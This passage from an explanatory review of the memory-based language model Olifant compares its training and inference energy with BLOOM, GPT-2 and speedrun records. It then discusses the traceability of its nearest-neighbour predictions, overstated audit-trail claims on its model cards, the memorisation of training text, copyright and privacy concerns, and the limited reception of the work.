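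The same problem affects a model in use. Luccioni and colleagues ran BLOOM as an online service for 18 days. It handled an average of 558 requests an hour and used 914 kWh, or about 4 watt-hours per request. Around three quarters of this energy was used to keep the model in memory. At the same rate of requests, the memory for an Olifant trie of 7 to 18 terabytes would use about 0.4 to 0.9 watt-hours per request, not counting the energy used for prediction. Olifant could therefore use at most four to eleven times less energy than BLOOM, depending on the size of the trie. On a busier service, the memory would use less energy per request.

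### Training a Transformer of GPT-2's size

BLOOM has more than 100 times as many parameters as the largest GPT-2, while Olifant's accuracy is still below GPT-2's. Much of the thousandfold saving therefore reflects the choice of a very large model for comparison. The computation needed to train a Transformer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. Scaling BLOOM's electricity use down on this basis gives a rough estimate of what smaller models would need for the same 350 billion tokens:

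| Model | Parameters | Estimated electricity | Compared with Olifant's 142 kWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | 176 billion | 433,000 kWh | 3,000 times |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 3,700 kWh | 26 times |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 1,900 kWh | 13 times |
| GPT-2 medium | 355 million | 870 kWh | 6 times |
| GPT-2 small | 124 million | 310 kWh | 2 times |

Small models tend to use GPUs less efficiently, so the true figures for the GPT-2 sizes may be somewhat higher. But Olifant's 142 kWh excludes electricity for the extra memory. Olifant would use more electricity than GPT-2 small if the 400 to 1,000 kWh for that memory were added.

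The table also assumes that both kinds of model need the same amount of text, but GPT-2 reached its accuracy with far fewer than 350 billion tokens. Van den Bosch and colleagues estimate that GPT-2's training text contained 8.9 billion tokens, though its developers trained it on that text several times. For someone choosing between the two methods, the electricity each needs to reach a given level of performance matters more, and for Transformers that amount has fallen quickly.

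Training GPT-2 XL in 2019 took OpenAI 168 hours on 32 of Google's AI chips and cost about $43,000. Willison (2026) quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who used nanochat, his open-source project for training small language models, to beat GPT-2 XL's score on a set of 22 tests. The training run took 3.04 hours on a server with eight H100 GPUs and cost about $73. By 5 February 2026, the best time on nanochat's *Time-to-GPT-2 Leaderboard* was 2.76 hours.

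Reaching the level of GPT-2 small takes much less. The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a model to a fixed level of prediction on web text as quickly as possible, again on eight H100s. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, counted 77 successive records between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. By October the record was 39.9 seconds.

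A server with eight H100s can draw about 10 kilowatts at full load. That gives the following rough estimates, in which Olifant's time and electricity grow in proportion to its training text:

| Training run | Time | Electricity |
|---|---|---|
| Olifant, 100 million tokens | 33 minutes | 0.04 kWh |
| GPT-2 small level, October 2026 | 39.9 seconds | 0.11 kWh |
| GPT-2 small level, March 2026 | 1.43 minutes | 0.24 kWh |
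| Olifant, 5 billion tokens | 28 hours | 2 kWh |
| GPT-2 small level, May 2024 | 45 minutes | 7.5 kWh |
| GPT-2 XL level, February 2026 | 2.76 hours | 28 kWh |
| Olifant, 350 billion tokens | 81 days | 142 kWh |

Training Olifant on five billion tokens, which brings it to about 30% accuracy, takes roughly 18 times as much electricity as training a more accurate Transformer with the method of October 2026. Olifant would still have used less electricity than such a Transformer trained with the method of May 2024. Training Olifant on as much text as BLOOM was trained on would take about five times as much electricity as training a model at the level of GPT-2 XL. So Olifant no longer saves electricity in training at the level of performance it has reached or might soon reach.

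The speedrun times leave out start-up work, such as compiling the program, and METR points out that the record omits failed attempts. But the methods are public, so anyone who uses them now needs energy only for the final run. The estimates for the GPU server also cover the entire machine, whereas CodeCarbon counts only part of the machine running Olifant, so the comparison should favour Olifant if anything.

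Olifant still takes very little time and energy to train on small collections of text. Training TRIBL2 on 4.9 million tokens took under two minutes and about 1.5 watt-hours on a computer without a GPU.

Stored token counts can also reduce the computation, and so the electricity, needed to train a neural network, as Magnusson and colleagues found with COUNT. In *N-gram hinted language modeling*, Brunborg (2026) cut the speedrun record from 39.9 to 6.7 seconds by retrieving such counts and giving them to a small Transformer as hints. That was a larger improvement than all the others since 2025 combined, though the saving in electricity is smaller if the timing excludes building the tables of counts. An earlier record also came from giving the network information about pairs of neighbouring tokens.

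## What can be traced, and how the work has been received

Some users might accept a less accurate model, even one that saves little energy, if they could see where its predictions come from. Olifant's users can inspect the stored examples behind a prediction, whereas nobody can tell from a neural model's parameters which training texts were responsible for one. Van den Bosch and colleagues therefore call Olifant's workings "simple and fully transparent".

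In their example, a text continues "membrane was synthesized" with "through". The four context tokens are "membrane", "was", "synthes" and "ized". TRIBL2, the hybrid mode, found stored examples that matched the last two tokens but none that also matched "was". Its neighbour search then returned 20 examples, all at the same distance because they all differed from the text in the first two tokens. "By" was by far their most common continuation, so TRIBL2 predicted "by". None of the 20 continued with "through", so the correct token had a probability of zero.

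TiMBL can print all 20 neighbours with the word that followed each. Two of them had identical contexts but were followed by different words, "from" and "without".

A developer can also use the list to work out why the prediction failed. Any stored example with "membrane" in the right position would have been closer than these 20, so the 20 must be every example of "synthesized" in the trie. The word never came straight after "was" in the training text. More scientific text would probably have helped. Such a direct diagnosis is hard to get from a neural model.

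### What the neighbours explain

The neighbours show why Olifant chose a word, but not whether the resulting sentence is true. Suppose the training text contains "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw", and a user types "Pierre Curie was born in". If each word is one token, Olifant uses only "Curie was born in", finds an exact match and predicts "Warsaw". Pierre Curie was born in Paris, so the output is false, even though the stored sentence is true and the trace leads to the right example.

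A user who saw the full sentence would spot the mistake at once, but "Marie" lies outside the five tokens that Olifant stored. To find the name, the user would need a link from the example to its source. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that a "hidden" lowest level of the trie could hold an identifier for each example's original document, but they don't report having built it. If each identifier took up an ordinary 40-byte node, a billion examples would add about 37 gigabytes to the 53 that TRIBL2's trie already needs. Without identifiers, a user can still search the public training text for the five tokens, which works well for rare phrases but badly for common ones.

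Longer outputs are also harder to check, because each list of neighbours explains only one token. With 100 million training tokens, TRIBL2 had an average of 87.5 candidates per prediction, each backed by at least one stored example. A 100-word answer, or about 130 tokens, would therefore rest on about 11,000 examples. Many of the lists are short enough to read, but together they don't explain the answer as a whole.

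Users of a neural model can also trace its output if the developers publish the training data. Liu, Blanton and colleagues, in *OLMoTrace*, describe a system that searches several trillion tokens in real time for documents with the same wording as the model's output. That is far more text than any Olifant model has stored, and the user gets a document instead of a five-token fragment. However, a matching document may not have influenced the neural model's output. Olifant's neighbours are certain to have determined its prediction, because the program calculates the prediction only from them.

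### Which models can show their examples

Only TRIBL2 and IB1-IG, the full neighbour search, can list neighbours. Van den Bosch and colleagues state that pruning limits IGTree to showing the distribution of next tokens and the depth of the match. In a case like the membrane example, IGTree could show that two tokens matched and how often each candidate followed them, but not the contexts.

Van den Bosch released chatbot models in three sizes on Hugging Face, all using IGTree. According to their model card, *OLIFANT EduFineweb Chatbot*, every prediction includes "references to specific training examples with similarity scores". As of March 2026, the card also advertised a "complete audit trail" for healthcare, finance and legal applications. The paper's account of IGTree contradicts the claim about training examples, and without those references there is little basis for advertising an audit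 trail.

The card's sample code doesn't provide the references either. It runs TiMBL with the option "-a1", which a comment in the code describes as IB1, the full neighbour search. According to Utrecht University's installation guide, "-a1" selects IGTree, which applies strong, lossy compression. The full trie needs "-a0" during training. Changing the option afterwards would not help, because the released files lack the pruned branches. The card also gets the first names of two of the paper's co-authors wrong, so it may not have been checked closely.

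Utrecht University's card for an earlier chatbot, another IGTree model, likewise says that it offers explanations based on nearest neighbours and "full provenance". That claim does hold for a smaller model, which, according to its Utrecht University card, uses TRIBL2 with four tokens of context and was trained on 24 million tokens of text. The line through all of TRIBL2's accuracy measurements implies that, with that much training text, about one prediction in five is correct. Anyone with enough memory can train a larger TRIBL2 model with the published code.

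Olifant's TRIBL2 mode produces about five times the emissions per token of its IGTree mode, so a user who wants TRIBL2's explanations has to give up part of the energy saving.

Even a TRIBL2 chatbot would not give a hospital or a bank the audit trail it needs. A bank that refuses a loan has to know which facts about the applicant led to the refusal. A record of which stored fragments came before the word "refused" in other texts doesn't contain that information.

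### How much training text Olifant can repeat

A model that stores its training text can also reproduce it, and van den Bosch and colleagues list this "intentional memorization" among Olifant's advantages. They tested it on 10,000 lines from the training set. For each token, they gave the model the four original tokens before it and checked whether the model's top prediction matched that token. They repeated the test with larger training sets that included the same lines.

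| Training tokens | TRIBL2 | IGTree | Chance that TRIBL2 gets 20 tokens in a row right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 486,655 (the test text alone) | 96.3% | 93.1% | 47% |
| 4.9 million | 92.7% | 89.6% | 22% |
| 100 million | 82.5% | 80.0% | 2% |

The last column is calculated as if errors were independent. At 82.5% accuracy, for example, the chance of 20 correct tokens in a row is 0.825²⁰, or about 0.02.

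TRIBL2 makes mistakes even on text it has stored because the same four tokens can have several continuations. After "at the end of", most texts continue with "the", so TRIBL2 predicts "the" even when the stored text continues with "a". A larger training set contains more of these competing continuations, which is why the scores fall.

The paper's summary, that Olifant can "recite" 80% or more of its training tokens, therefore suggests more than the test measured. The test gave the model the correct context for each token, even after a wrong prediction. When Olifant writes freely, a wrong token becomes part of the context, and the text is likely to drift from the original. At 82.5% accuracy, the average run before the first error would be about five tokens. Errors probably cluster in passages full of stock phrases, though, so Olifant would reproduce distinctive passages in longer runs.

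Van den Bosch and colleagues contrast these results with those of neural models, which they say have difficulty reproducing long stretches of training text. The results are not comparable, because studies of neural models usually have the model generate a long passage on its own, whereas Olifant was given the correct context at every step.

A wider context would make Olifant much better at reciting its training text. The largest of the three chatbot models uses a context of sixteen tokens, and a sequence that long seldom occurs with two different continuations. Pruning doesn't stop IGTree from reproducing such examples, so once a prompt matches a passage in the training text, this model could probably repeat a long stretch of it almost word for word. Van den Bosch and colleagues tested memorisation only with four tokens, so the size of the effect is unknown, but the model card lists recitations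 among the things the chatbot does best.

### Copyright and privacy

Lawyers can argue about whether a neural model's parameters contain a copy of the training text, but they have much less room to argue about Olifant's full trie. On his page for the predecessor program, *WOPR*, Van den Bosch acknowledges that "there can also be no doubt" that such models memorise patterns in their training data.

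The stored pieces are short, but each five-token piece shares four tokens with the next one from the same document, so anyone with the model file could chain them into longer passages wherever a four-token sequence has only one continuation. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in the 2009 Infopaq case that even an eleven-word extract can be a partial reproduction of a work if it expresses the author's own intellectual creation. At about 1.3 tokens per English word, an example with four tokens of context covers roughly four words, and one with sixteen covers about thirteen. EU law has exceptions for text mining, so storing such extracts is not necessarily an infringement.

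For the released models, the practical risk is modest because EduFineWeb is already public. The risk is greater for an organisation that trains Olifant on private text, such as patient records. A rare context, like a patient's name, may have only one continuation in the training data, and the model would supply it to anyone who typed the name. The explanations would increase the risk because they show users pieces of that data. The healthcare applications advertised in the model card are therefore among the riskiest uses for such a model.

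Magnusson and colleagues raise a similar concern about COUNT, their method for helping neural networks with stored token counts. They consider tables of these counts less sensitive than the raw text, but warn that counts for long sequences in rare contexts can still reveal fragments of it. The warning applies more strongly to TRIBL2's trie because, unlike COUNT's tables, it keeps every continuation, including those that occurred only once.

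A full trie should make it fairly easy to delete a document. A developer who has the text could cut it into examples again and subtract each one from the counts along its path. The position weights would be very slightly out of date, but none of the document's wording would remain unless other documents shared it. Removing a text's influence from a neural network is much harder. Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest a milder approach, lowering the weight of stored examples to imitate forgetting. With IGTree, a deletion could mean that the program needs branches it has already pruned, so the developer would have to retrain the model.

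Other researchers hope to get similar benefits from a neural design. *MeMo* (2025) proposes a language model made of layers of associative memories, which store sequences of tokens explicitly. It describes such models as "transparent and editable by design". Its experiments showed that the model can memorise token sequences.

### Reception

Olifant has attracted little visible attention so far. Van den Bosch posted the paper on Hugging Face on 28 October 2025, three days after its publication. A copy of the page shows three models and two online demonstrations by van den Bosch and colleagues linked to the paper, and the only comment is van den Bosch's own. The small TRIBL2 model had 8 downloads in one month and the earlier chatbot had 14. Hugging Face doesn't track downloads of the newer chatbot models, and these counts leave out anyone who installed the software elsewhere and trained a model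 from scratch.

Utrecht University's Centre for Digital Humanities organised an online lecture and demonstration, which the University of Groningen's announcement, *Lecture + demo*, dates to 26 February 2026. Van den Bosch was to speak for half an hour and then spend 45 minutes showing participants how to train, fine-tune and run models. The event was open to all, though working with Olifant required some knowledge of Python. Groningen's announcement has the same text as Utrecht's, so it is publicity rather than an independent assessment.

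The follow-up work comes from people who also co-wrote the Olifant paper. Van den Bosch wrote the study of speculative decoding, and Ainhoa Risco Patón and Teun Buijse wrote the two Utrecht theses. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no peer-reviewed version of the paper, citation by an outside group, independent replication, Dutch press coverage or published criticism. Replication would be especially useful for the energy measurements, which come from single runs.

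Part of the reason may be practical. Hugging Face's standard tools are built for neural networks, so users have to install TiMBL separately and allow the platform's software to run custom code. The installation guide also rules out Windows, and none of the commercial hosting services connected to Hugging Face offers the models. Van den Bosch and colleagues write that for wide adoption, either Olifant would have to follow the platforms' conventions or the platforms would have to support more kinds of model. Van den Bosch has continued some work on the first option. The TRIBL2 model runs through Hugging Face's usual programming interface, and his Hugging Face profile shows an update to the demonstration server in about March 2026.
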